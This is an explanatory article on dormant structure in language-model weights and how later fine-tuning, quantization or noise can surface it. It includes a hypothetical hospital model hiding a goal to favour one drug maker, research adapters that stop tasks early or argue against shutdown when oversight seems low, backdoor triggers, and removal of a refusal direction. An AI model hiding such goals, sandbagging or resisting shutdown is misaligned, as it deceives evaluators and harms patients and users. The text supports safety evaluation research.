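# Dormant structure in AI models and what later training brings out

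## Weights, answers and later training

Dormant structure in an AI model is anything encoded in the model's weights that does not show in its answers now but would show after some later change to the weights. It can be a capability, a body of knowledge or a disposition such as a goal. Developers and users routinely change models after the first round of training, but many judgments about a model's safety rest on answers it gave before those changes.

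### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. With its weights fixed, a network computes a single function from inputs to outputs. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. The model computes p_θ(y | x), where θ is the full set of weights, x is the input and y is a possible next token. To write an answer, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats the calculation.

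A model's weights are distinct from the function they compute, which maps inputs to outputs. Someone who chats with the model sees only its outputs for the inputs they try, whereas anyone who downloads the weights and has enough hardware can compute the output for any input.

Training is the search for good weights. It begins from an initialization, meaning the weights the model has when a given training run starts: random numbers for a new network, the finished weights for one that somebody wants to train further. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are bad, and the training program reduces it by gradient descent. For each weight, the program computes how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

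θ_new = θ_old − η · (gradient of the loss at θ_old)

A network with a single weight w that multiplies its input computes f(x) = wx. If w is 1, the input is 2 and the correct output is 6, the network outputs 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 · (2 − 6) · 2 = −16, so with a step size η of 0.1 the weight moves from 1 to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and the squared error falls to 0.64. Training a language model repeats this step many times with billions of weights. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11.

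That loss depends on a network's outputs, not on how it produces them. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples therefore incur exactly the same loss, whatever else their weights encode. Many recipes add a small penalty on the size of the weights, but this penalty does not depend on what they encode. By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of how the loss changes with the output and how the output changes with each weight. The second factor depends on the inside of the network, so two networks that now give the same answer to every input can give different answers after the next training step.

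### What happens to a model after it is finished

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with example answers, and its loss is the next-token loss just described. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a related method, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) use both methods in *How to train your model organism* and compute the loss over the response tokens only.

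In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, so none need to be written for it. A grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grader, too, normally works from outputs.

Low-rank adapters, or LoRAs, reduce the number of weights that fine-tuning has to train. The trainer freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices B and A, giving W + BA. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, they hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than one percent as many as W. The adapter is a small separate file that other people can add to their own copy of the base model, at full or partial strength. Wang and colleagues use partial strength when they merge a fine-tuned model back toward its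 starting point. They add (1 − q) times the original weights to q times the tuned ones, which for an adapter is the same as multiplying BA by q.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the classical form, in which a smaller student learns to match the teacher's "softened" outputs, a somewhat flattened version of its full probability distribution. Developers also distill by fine-tuning the student on text generated by the teacher. Either way, only the teacher's outputs reach the student, which has its own weights and often, as *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) notes, a different architecture.

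Some modifications need no training. Quantization rounds the weights so that each takes up less memory. A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values, which are multiplied by a scale factor shared with neighboring weights. The 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.8, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, needs 56 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and 16 to 19 gigabytes at 4 bits, according to *Qwen3.8*, Unsloth's guide to running the model on one's own machine. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little to the output. Researchers sometimes also add small random numbers to all the weights to see how this affects the model's behavior. In their simplest forms, these three operations don't minimize a loss, so nothing steers them toward or away from any particular behavior. Developers also combine them with training. For the Apertus family of open models, *Apertus LLM Family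 Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes a recipe in which the rounded model learns to match the outputs of a teacher model, usually the same model before rounding.

All this is ordinary practice. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, now holds more than three million public ones, and people have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's autumn survey. The summer edition of that survey, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day over the first seven months of 2026. These counts exaggerate the models' practical importance, since about half of the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads when Hugging Face (2026) reported on it in March. But according to the same report, individuals and small groups who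 quantize, adapt and redistribute base models now shape a meaningful part of what typical users can run. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, traced downloads of 851,000 models from 2020 to 2025 and found a fivefold rise in the use of quantization. Companies that keep their weights private also change them when they update a model or compress it to serve it more cheaply. As a result, the model someone uses often has different weights from the version an evaluator examined.

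### A goal that changes no answer

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer questions about medicines. The model's weights encode a goal of steering prescriptions toward one manufacturer, but for every possible query, the model gives each answer exactly the same probability as a model without that goal would. Is the goal harmless?

As long as the weights don't change, it is hard to see how the goal could hurt anyone. The model affects the world through its outputs, which are the same as the innocent model's. The goal is behaviorally inert, meaning that it doesn't change the answers. In this example that is true for every possible input, which is a much stronger condition than being true for the inputs somebody tested or those likely to come up in use.

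Then the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own discharge letters, or the IT department quantizes it to fit a cheaper machine. Any assurance from the equal answers applied only to the old weights. With the new weights, the hidden goal might begin to influence what the model recommends, in which case the change has surfaced it. The goal might also stay inert, or the fine-tuning might remove it. A model that never had the goal might also start to favor the same manufacturer after the same training, because the discharge letters favor it. Telling these cases apart requires such a model as a control, given the same later training. If the two models still behave alike afterwards, the hidden goal made no difference to the effect of that change, though another change could still bring it out.

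If a goal shows in none of a model's answers, anyone who claims it exists needs other evidence. That evidence can come from the network's internal calculations, or from how the model behaves after someone changes its weights. The problem is milder for capabilities, because a test can at least show whether a model that used to fail at chess problems now solves them.

The question matters in practice because much of AI safety relies on models' answers. An evaluator typically sends a model a set of prompts and scores the replies. Such a test can miss bad behavior on prompts outside the set, a known weakness that evaluators try to reduce with more and better prompts. Better prompts would not remove the doubt about later versions of the hospital's model, which would pass even a test that covered every possible prompt. Some proposals for building safe systems also rely on answers. One is Scientist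 AI, a plan by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a predictor whose training aims at the one correct probability for every query. Such training would seem to leave no answers for a hidden goal to change.

Someone could also create dormant structure on purpose. *Watch your steps*, a paper on the security of fine-tuning, considers an attacker who publishes an open model designed to behave badly after a user fine-tunes it. During training, the attacker simulates a future user's fine-tuning and optimizes for bad behavior in the simulated result. A second part of the objective keeps the published model capable and well behaved.

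### Model organisms

Researchers seldom know what a model learned in ordinary training but does not show, so they deliberately give a model a known flaw and then test methods for finding or removing it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that when misbehavior arises naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control. Researchers call the flawed model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

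Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning an existing model on a narrow dataset. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) describe two common kinds of data: sample conversations in which an assistant displays the behavior, and invented documents, such as news articles, that presuppose it. Researchers have used such documents to make a model accept a set of false facts about baking cakes. A careful design also includes a control. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses five pairs of adapters for one small Qwen model. One adapter in each pair has a flaw, such as stopping partway through a long task or arguing against shutting an AI system down, that appears only when the instructions at the start of the conversation suggest little oversight. The other adapter was trained on the same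 user prompts with well-behaved answers throughout.

Most of the evidence on dormant structure comes from models in which researchers planted it, and there are good reasons to doubt that planted structure resembles what ordinary training leaves behind. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues ran 33 of these "model organisms" and the original models on random web text, and compared their internal activations (the intermediate numbers in the calculation) over the first few tokens. The differences contained information about the planted behavior even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI investigator given these differences did over 30 times better at naming specific details of the fine-tuning than investigators that could only chat with the models. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to datasets in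 which every example shares a theme. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behavior less well.

Planting a hidden rule can also damage a model. Wang and colleagues re-examined a published set of models that followed a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' developers had trained them to reply with a single "yes" or "no", and when Wang and colleagues asked one of them to explain its decision, it gave no explanation. Such a model is a poor stand-in for a working assistant with a hidden rule.

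The training method affects how easily a behavior can be read from a model's internals, even when the behavior itself is the same. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 model organisms with three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and tuned each so that the quirk appeared about equally often within a family. How easily their tools could read the quirk still varied widely with the method, and it was generally far harder to read in students that had acquired it by distillation.

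A model organism can show that a certain kind of dormant structure is possible and that a certain kind of training brings it out, but not how often ordinary training produces such structure. Its measurements also can't be assumed to hold for structure that forms in ordinary training, because a behavior added in a few hours of fine-tuning may be easier to remove, or easier to bring out, than one that formed gradually throughout training.

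## How two models can give the same answers and differ inside

A model with three weights is enough to show that equal answers do not guarantee equal responses to training. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes

f(x) = a · (b1·x1 + b2·x2)

The weights b1 and b2 combine the inputs into one hidden number, and a scales that number to give the output. If a is 0, the output is 0 on every input, whatever b1 and b2 are. Model A has b = (1, 5) and model B has b = (1, 0), but because a is 0 in both, the 5 in model A makes no difference to any answer. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, calls such networks functionally equivalent because they give the same output on every possible input.

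### One training step

Now train both models for one step on a single example, x = (1, 0) with target y = 1. The loss is ½(f − y)² and the learning rate is 0.5. Both models output 0, so the error f − y is −1. The chain rule gives the gradients:

for a: (f − y) · (b1·x1 + b2·x2) = −1 · 1 = −1

for b1: (f − y) · a · x1 = −1 · 0 · 1 = 0

for b2: (f − y) · a · x2 = −1 · 0 · 0 = 0

The gradients are the same in A and B because x2 is 0, so b2 has no effect on them. In both models, a moves from 0 to 0.5 and b does not change. Both now output 0.5 on the training example. But on x = (0, 1), which was not in the training data, A outputs 0.5 · 5 = 2.5 and B outputs 0.

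| | A on (1, 0) | B on (1, 0) | A on (0, 1) | B on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| After three steps | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.19 | 0 |
| No training, a nudged to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The training example contains no information about x2, and model B, the control, learns nothing about it. A's output of 2.5 therefore comes from a weight it already had. Two more steps on the same example bring both models close to the target and push A's output on (0, 1) above 4. Both models have the same training loss throughout, so a developer watching the loss would see no difference.

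The last row of the table shows that the change doesn't have to come from training. If an error moves a from 0 to 0.1, A outputs 0.5 on (0, 1) and B still outputs 0. Quantization usually keeps an exact zero at zero, but a part of a network can also be inert because two contributions cancel. Two hidden units with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights of 1 and −1 add nothing to the output on any input. If rounding turns the 1 into 1.1, they add a tenth of their shared activation to the output.

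### Why the outputs don't settle the response

The same reasoning works for a network of any size. A small gradient step on an example x with target y changes each weight θi by −η · (f(x) − y) · ∂f(x)/∂θi. To first order, the output on some other input x′ then changes by

Δf(x′) ≈ −η · (f(x) − y) · Σi [∂f(x′)/∂θi · ∂f(x)/∂θi]

The model's function determines f(x), and therefore the error, but not the sum, because the derivatives in the sum depend on the network's internals. In the example, only the derivative with respect to a is nonzero, so the sum is 5 · 1 for A and 0 · 1 for B. Multiplying by 0.5 gives the outputs of 2.5 and 0. Networks with the same architecture and weights have the same derivatives. This is why a shared initialization matters so much in distillation, which a later section covers.

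Some differences between networks that give the same answers have no effect on later training. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that leave a network's outputs the same. The simplest is reordering the units in a layer together with their connections. A reordered network responds to gradient descent exactly as the original does.

Rescaling does affect training. The weights a = 1, b = (1, 0) and a = 10, b = (0.1, 0) both give f(x) = x1. For a step on x = (1, 0), the sum in the formula is 1² + 1² = 2 with the first set of weights and 0.1² + 10² = 100.01 with the second, so the same small error changes the second model's output about fifty times as much. But in this small case, rescaling changes only how fast the model learns and adds no content of its own, unlike model A's 5.

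For some architectures, the function a network computes nearly determines its weights. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem about networks whose hidden units apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Under certain conditions, two such networks that compute the same function have the same weights, apart from the order of the units and some flipped signs. But those conditions exclude redundant units, and a unit with an outgoing weight of zero is redundant, so the theorem does not rule out the kind of structure in model A.

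Language models have a great deal of this freedom. Their attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, each contain a value matrix and an output matrix, applied in sequence. As Zhao and colleagues explain, multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the model's output unchanged on every possible input. In a head with 128 dimensions, that invertible matrix has 16,384 entries to choose. Many more sets of weights agree on a particular batch of data, so two models that match on a test set can differ inside even more.

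Some optimization researchers use these differences in a technique called symmetry teleportation, in which the training program occasionally jumps to an equivalent set of weights from which the loss falls faster. The jump leaves the loss unchanged, but *ARO* (2026) points out in a discussion of the technique that gradients can vary dramatically between equivalent points.

Evidence from language models is less exact, because nobody trains two of them to give identical outputs on every input. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models with similar losses before fine-tuning could differ in how well they learned the tasks. In one case, with a billion-weight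 OLMo-2 model and a long training run, the standard decay of 0.1 gave better predictions than 0.3 before fine-tuning but worse results on reasoning tasks afterwards. The section on unlearning describes a closer match to the three-weight example, in models trained to copy the outputs of a model that never learned the unwanted material.

### The elephant in the hidden layer

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the complete set of solutions for two-layer linear networks of any size. The first matrix in such a network turns the input x into hidden activity, h = W1·x, and the second turns the hidden activity into the output, W2·h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with Q·W1 and W2 with W2·Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity from h to Q·h but leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

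The family is even larger when the network has more hidden units than the task needs. The first matrix can send irrelevant parts of the input into the spare dimensions, as long as the second matrix gives them zero weight or cancels their effect. Model A is a small example, because b2 brings x2 into the hidden number and a = 0 keeps it out of the output.

Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom this leaves, using a task in which a network learns the position of each item in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden activity for the items forms the shape of an elephant. A researcher who studied that activity would find a clear pattern but learn nothing about the task from it.

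They did something similar with a nonlinear network that has 1,024 hidden units and recognizes handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit for every training image stayed the same. This is much weaker than functional equivalence because it covers only the predicted labels on the training images. But they also made changes that preserve the output exactly on every input. One adds hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, which applies the method from model A to a working classifier.

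Braun and colleagues found that a network's outputs can put almost no constraint on its hidden activity, so correct answers alone don't show that the network contains only what the task requires. However, a picture in the hidden activity isn't a goal, and they tested their altered networks by adding noise, not by training them further.

### What finite experiments can establish

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the question of how much access an evaluator would need to tell A from B as a measurement problem. In each trial of an experiment, someone sets certain inputs or internal values, runs the network and records the result. For any claim about the mechanism, the paper defines D* as the average evidence per trial, under the best available design, that separates the actual network from the hardest-to-distinguish network for which the claim is false.

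If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is positive, an experimenter who accepts an error rate of α needs on average at least ln(1/α)/D* trials. With an error rate of 5 percent and a D* of 0.01, the minimum average is about 300 trials.

The claim that b2 is smaller than 1 is true of model B and false of model A. An experiment that only feeds in inputs and reads outputs gets 0 every time from both models, so D* is zero and a million queries provide no more evidence than one. Reading the hidden number on x = (0, 1) settles the question, since it is 5 in A and 0 in B. A training step on (1, 0) would also separate them, but only if the evaluator tests (0, 1) afterwards.

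He and colleagues built a pair of this kind from noisy units. One network has four units that feed back into one another, and the other is a chain without feedback. At a fixed delay, both give every output with the same probability for every input. Their integrated information, a quantity that one theory identifies with consciousness, is 0.28 bits in the first network and zero in the chain. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four. But if one of the four units goes unrecorded, networks whose integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits can still produce identical data.

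Ordinary training also produces networks that perform equally well through different mechanisms. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer in each network. To test a set, they copied its units' activity from a run on another input and checked whether the output matched the answer for that other input in more than 90 percent of cases. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Among language models from one family that recall countries' capitals with at least 99.9 percent accuracy, the version with 1.5 billion weights needs two attention heads for the task, while the versions with 0.5 billion and 3 billion need three.

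Researchers with access to a model's internals can establish many claims of this kind with a practical number of interventions. In seven language models of up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. In five of the models they showed, with at most 200 queries, that removing one particular direction from the internal activity stops the model from refusing most harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from between 65 and 91 percent to at most 1.4 percent. This dependence on one direction had not been visible in the models' answers.

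The number of interventions needed depends heavily on the claim. An experimenter can show that some pair of heads is enough for a task by finding one pair that works. Showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every candidate, which took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model. Where a task needed three heads, ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. Showing that a model contains no dormant goal also requires ruling out every candidate, and nobody has a list of the candidates. All the claims that He and colleagues established in language models concern mechanisms behind observable behavior, such as answering a question or refusing a request. For a goal that changes no answer, researchers would first have to specify what measurement inside the network would count as finding it.

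### Weight decay and noise

The 5 in Model A stays at 5 only if nothing shrinks it, and most training recipes include something that does. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, in addition to the gradient update. Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. According to Han and colleagues, 0.1 has become a kind of default for λ. With that value and a learning rate of 0.001, the factor is 0.9999.

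Suppose model A keeps training on examples whose correct answer is 0. Its errors and gradients are all zero, so only the decay changes its weights. After 10,000 steps, about 37 percent of b is left, and b2 has fallen from 5 to 1.84. After 50,000 steps, 0.7 percent is left. The effect on later training shrinks faster than the weights, because b1 decays too and the gradient for a is proportional to b1. The fine-tuning step that originally produced an output of 2.5 on (0, 1) produces 0.34 after 10,000 steps of decay.

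Gradient descent without weight decay has no such tendency. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) studies quantities that stay constant during training in the limit of very small steps, whatever the data. For the three-weight model, that quantity is a² − (b1² + b2²). It is −26 for A and −1 for B, so no amount of such training on any data could give the two models the same weights. With finite steps, the quantity stays constant only approximately. With weight decay, it shrinks exponentially and is zero at the optimum. Then a² = b1² + b2², so a model with a = 0 must also have b = (0, 0) and cannot contain an inert 5. For a simplified version of Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantities in two-layer linear networks except in the smallest case. Even with this optimizer, a weight whose gradient is always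 zero stays the same unless something like weight decay changes it.

The analysis by Braun and colleagues reaches the same conclusion. When a solution has the smallest total of squared weights that the task allows, the data determine its hidden activity, apart from rotations and reflections. The elephant does not appear in such a solution because it would require larger weights than the task needs.

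Requiring robustness to noise in the weights has a similar effect. Braun and colleagues show that random errors in the weights raise the expected loss by an amount that grows with the squared hidden activity on the training inputs and the squared second-layer weights. In the three-weight example, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight give A an average squared output of about 0.25 on x = (0, 1), compared with 0.0001 for B. Weight noise also raised the digit classifiers' test error faster when the network contained the inserted idle units. Requiring robustness to input noise or good performance on new data does not put comparable pressure on hidden activity.

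Weight noise, though, penalizes only hidden activity that the training inputs produce. If x2 is 0 in every training example, A's 5 adds no penalty under noise, and a network selected for robustness could keep it. Weight decay would still remove it, because decay acts on the weight whether or not any input uses it. Structure that responds only to something absent from the training data, such as a rare phrase, is therefore more likely to survive noise than decay.

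In practice, the strength of the decay depends on the length of the run. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained about 400 language models to find the best settings. They measured decay by its timescale, 1/(ηλ) steps, the time an idle weight takes to fall to 37 percent of its size at a constant learning rate. The best timescale was about as long as the whole run for models trained on one token per weight, and about one percent of the run at 1,000 tokens per weight. At the higher ratio, a weight idle since early in training would shrink to almost nothing. But learning rates usually fall toward zero near the end of a run, so idle structure that forms late has less time to fade.

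Weight decay during fine-tuning barely shrinks idle weights. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink an idle weight by only 0.1 percent. Low-rank adapters leave the original weights frozen, so decay doesn't shrink those weights at all. Dormant structure that is still present when a developer releases a model can therefore easily survive the weight decay in its users' fine-tuning, though the new gradients may still change it.

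Weight decay also doesn't eliminate weights that the gradients maintain. If model A has a second output, c · (b1·x1 + b2·x2), and that output is trained on a task that needs x2, the gradients will maintain b2. A small change in a would then still be enough to make the first output respond to x2. Similarly, the hospital model from the previous section has to know which company makes which medicine to answer ordinary questions, so training preserves that knowledge, and a goal of favoring one company might need few additional weights. Inert structure is therefore possible in principle, but ordinary regularization works against it. Structure is most likely to survive a long training run if it formed late or shares most of its weights with something the model uses.

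## What counts as dormant, and how surfacing differs from teaching

Model A from the previous section gives the same output as model B on every input. Most of the hidden structure researchers have studied is inert in a weaker sense, because some input would bring it out without any change to the weights.

### Three degrees of inertness

A structure is behaviorally inert on a set of inputs if an otherwise identical model without it would give the same output probabilities for every input in the set. The set can be the inputs someone has tested, the inputs likely to come up in use, or all possible inputs.

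Evaluators need statistics to infer how a model will behave on likely inputs from how it behaved on tested ones. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real use and never sees a certain bad behavior. The evaluator can then be 95 percent confident that the behavior occurs on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts. If the model answers a million queries a day, that still allows up to about 300 bad answers a day.

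Testing cannot cover every possible input, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^50 different sequences of just ten tokens. Showing that a structure is inert on every input requires an argument from the weights, such as the observation that a is 0 in model A.

| | Inputs tested | Inputs likely in use | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill behind a long random password | Inert, unless the tester has the password | Inert, unless a user has the password | Not inert |
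| Backdoor triggered by a future date | Inert, unless the tester tries that date | Inert until the date arrives | Not inert |
| Internal branch with an outgoing weight of zero | Inert | Inert | Inert |

The date example shows that a structure can become active when the inputs change, even if the weights stay the same. Password-locked skills and backdoors therefore count as dormant only on inputs without the password or trigger. They are convenient for research because, unlike a branch that is inert on every input, they can be activated without changing the weights. An experimenter who knows the password can enter it to confirm that the skill is there, then test whether fine-tuning brings it out without the password.

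### Capability, knowledge, disposition and goal

A capability is the ability to do a task well. Knowledge is information encoded in the weights that might be used in many different tasks. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not the response is good. A goal requires more than a tendency, because it leads a system to choose whichever available action serves some outcome, so the action changes when the circumstances do.

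The hospital model from the first section could have all four. It knows which company makes each medicine and is capable of writing a persuasive recommendation. It might have a disposition to name one company's product whenever several products would work. If it had the goal of raising that company's sales, it would also play down a side effect in one conversation and leave out a cheaper alternative in another.

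Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a thermostat example that helps distinguish a goal from a fixed response. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it makes a cold room colder. A system that pursued a target temperature more flexibly would notice the change and reverse its signal. An evaluator can therefore test for a goal by changing which action leads to the outcome and checking whether the system switches actions.

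These four things also need different conditions to surface. A dormant capability needs a connection between the task and the part of the network that can do it, which a few demonstrations may provide. Knowledge needs a question that calls for it and a path from the question to the stored information. A disposition needs the right circumstances and nothing blocking the response. A goal needs influence over the outputs, and the model needs enough knowledge and capability to identify which outputs serve that goal. If the hospital model didn't know who makes which medicine, its goal could gain influence over its answers without visibly biasing them.

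Capabilities and goals also require different evidence. A correct solution to a hard chess problem is good evidence of a capability, but one biased recommendation is poor evidence of a goal, because a mistake or a simple habit could produce it.

### What a prompt can bring out

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines three terms for describing a model's capabilities. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. The capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor who doesn't know any prompt that works.

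Their example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't reasonably include a French-English dictionary, because even a model with no French could look the words up.

By these definitions, a password-locked model has its locked skill, which is hidden from an auditor but not from whoever set the password. The definitions also make it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since an untried prompt might elicit it.

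Greenblatt and colleagues' definition covers capabilities that a user could exploit by sending prompts or that a misaligned model could use. They note that it leaves out capabilities that only fine-tuning brings out, so someone with access to the weights could exploit more than it covers. No prompt brings out the 5 in model A, so by this definition model A possesses no capability that model B lacks.

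The dictionary example shows one way to extend the definition to training. Fine-tuning on ten translated words might be enough to make a model that has already learned French start translating, while fine-tuning on fifty thousand dictionary entries could teach French to a model that had learned none. Training surfaces something, rather than teaching it, when the training itself doesn't provide what appears afterwards.

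### Three tests for surfacing

The most direct test is to compare the suspect model with a control given the same later training, as in the hospital example. A control is easy to make when researchers planted the structure, because they can use a copy of the original model without it. If the model learned the structure in its original training, a proper control would need another full training run with the relevant material filtered out, which is expensive.

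Another test uses training data that do not contain the thing in question. Model A learned to respond to x2 from an example in which x2 was 0. Similarly, the hospital could fine-tune its model on discharge letters that never mention the suspected manufacturer. But models generalize, so they can learn things that are not stated in the data. The letters might favor older medicines, many of which happen to come from that manufacturer, and a control fine-tuned on the same letters would pick up the same bias.

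The amount of training needed also helps distinguish surfacing from teaching. A model can learn from ten examples that the user wants translations, but it cannot learn the vocabulary of French from so few. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" A model that can already do the sum may need only one example to learn which response the user wants.

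Comparing the amount of training with that needed by a control gives a simple measure:

R = examples the suspect needs to reach a target score / examples the control needs

Suppose both models solve 10 percent of a set of chess problems and the target is 80 percent. The suspect reaches the target after 40 examples and the control after 4,000, so R, the ratio of the two, is 0.01. We would expect a ratio this low if the skill was suppressed in the suspect. If a developer had removed the skill, R would be close to 1. Values in between are harder to interpret, and no natural threshold separates surfacing from teaching.

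### A model that learns everything fast

A capable model may need only 40 examples to learn chess problems because it learns most things that quickly. An equally fast control will need about the same number, so comparing the two won't suggest surfacing. A slower control will need more, which makes ordinary learning look like surfacing. To correct for this, an evaluator can also measure R on unrelated tasks that are new to both models, then divide the chess R by the R for those tasks. The numbers in this table are again invented.

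| | Chess: suspect / control | Unrelated tasks: suspect / control | Adjusted R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden skill, matched control | 40 / 4,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 | 0.01 |
| Fast learner, equally fast control | 40 / 50 | 30 / 38 | about 1 |
| Fast learner, slow control | 40 / 4,000 | 30 / 3,000 | 1 |

The correction fails if both models need only one or two examples, because the ratio then can't get much lower. When testing for knowledge, an evaluator can avoid this problem by using arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of invented people. The evaluator fine-tunes a model on half of the birthdays and tests it on the other half. However fast the model learns, it can't work out the remaining dates from the first half, so correct answers must come from information already in the weights.

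One skill often contains parts of another, so whether a model already had a capability is partly a matter of degree. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbols, cut the information it needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Such a model would have a low R for that task without having had the finished skill.

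A high R doesn't prove that a skill is absent either, because the training method may be poor. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared techniques for bringing out skills they had hidden behind passwords. They write in a summary that fine-tuning worked best, showing the model examples in the prompt worked reasonably well, and directly manipulating the model's internal activations was ineffective. An evaluator who had tried only the last technique could have concluded that the skills were absent.

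### Counting bits and parameters

A count of examples treats a one-letter answer and a page of computer code as equal, although the code carries far more information. Donoway and colleagues count bits instead. They record the model's loss on each example just before it trains on it, subtract the final model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σi (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

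They call the total excess description length, or EDL. With logarithms to base 2 instead of natural ones, the loss is in bits.

In an invented example, the suspect and the control are both trained on multiple-choice questions with four options. Both start by guessing, at a loss of 2 bits, and end at 0.2 bits. The suspect's loss is 2 bits on the first example, 0.5 on the second and 0.2 from then on. That is 1.8 bits and then 0.3 bits above its final loss, so its EDL is 2.1 bits. The control's loss falls steadily from 2 to 0.2 bits over 1,000 examples, an average excess of 0.9 bits, so its EDL is about 900 bits. The control absorbed over 400 times as much information as the suspect, although both started and finished with the same loss.

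In language models of 1 to 14 billion weights, Donoway and colleagues found that as the dataset grows, EDL per token falls from the start if the capability is already there, but rises at first if training has to teach it. One of their simplified models suggests a reason for the rise. If a task requires many separate concepts, each new example helps more as the model gets closer to having seen them all. When they shuffled the answers at random, EDL dropped to nearly zero, so the measure doesn't just count training effort. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports distinct patterns for elicitation and teaching across arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Its controlled experiments link these patterns causally to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand.

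EDL has limits that matter for dormant structure. It depends on the training method, and the current theory covers only supervised fine-tuning. A model may also improve early on by learning the format of the answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. EDL also averages over inputs, so if fine-tuning changes the model's behavior on one input in 10,000 and saves 5 bits there, the average gain is only 0.0005 bits per example. An evaluator looking for a rare behavior has to measure it on the inputs where it would appear.

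Another way to limit how much training can teach is to limit the number of weights it can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained small, randomly chosen sets of weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. The result held across model families, sizes and types of task.

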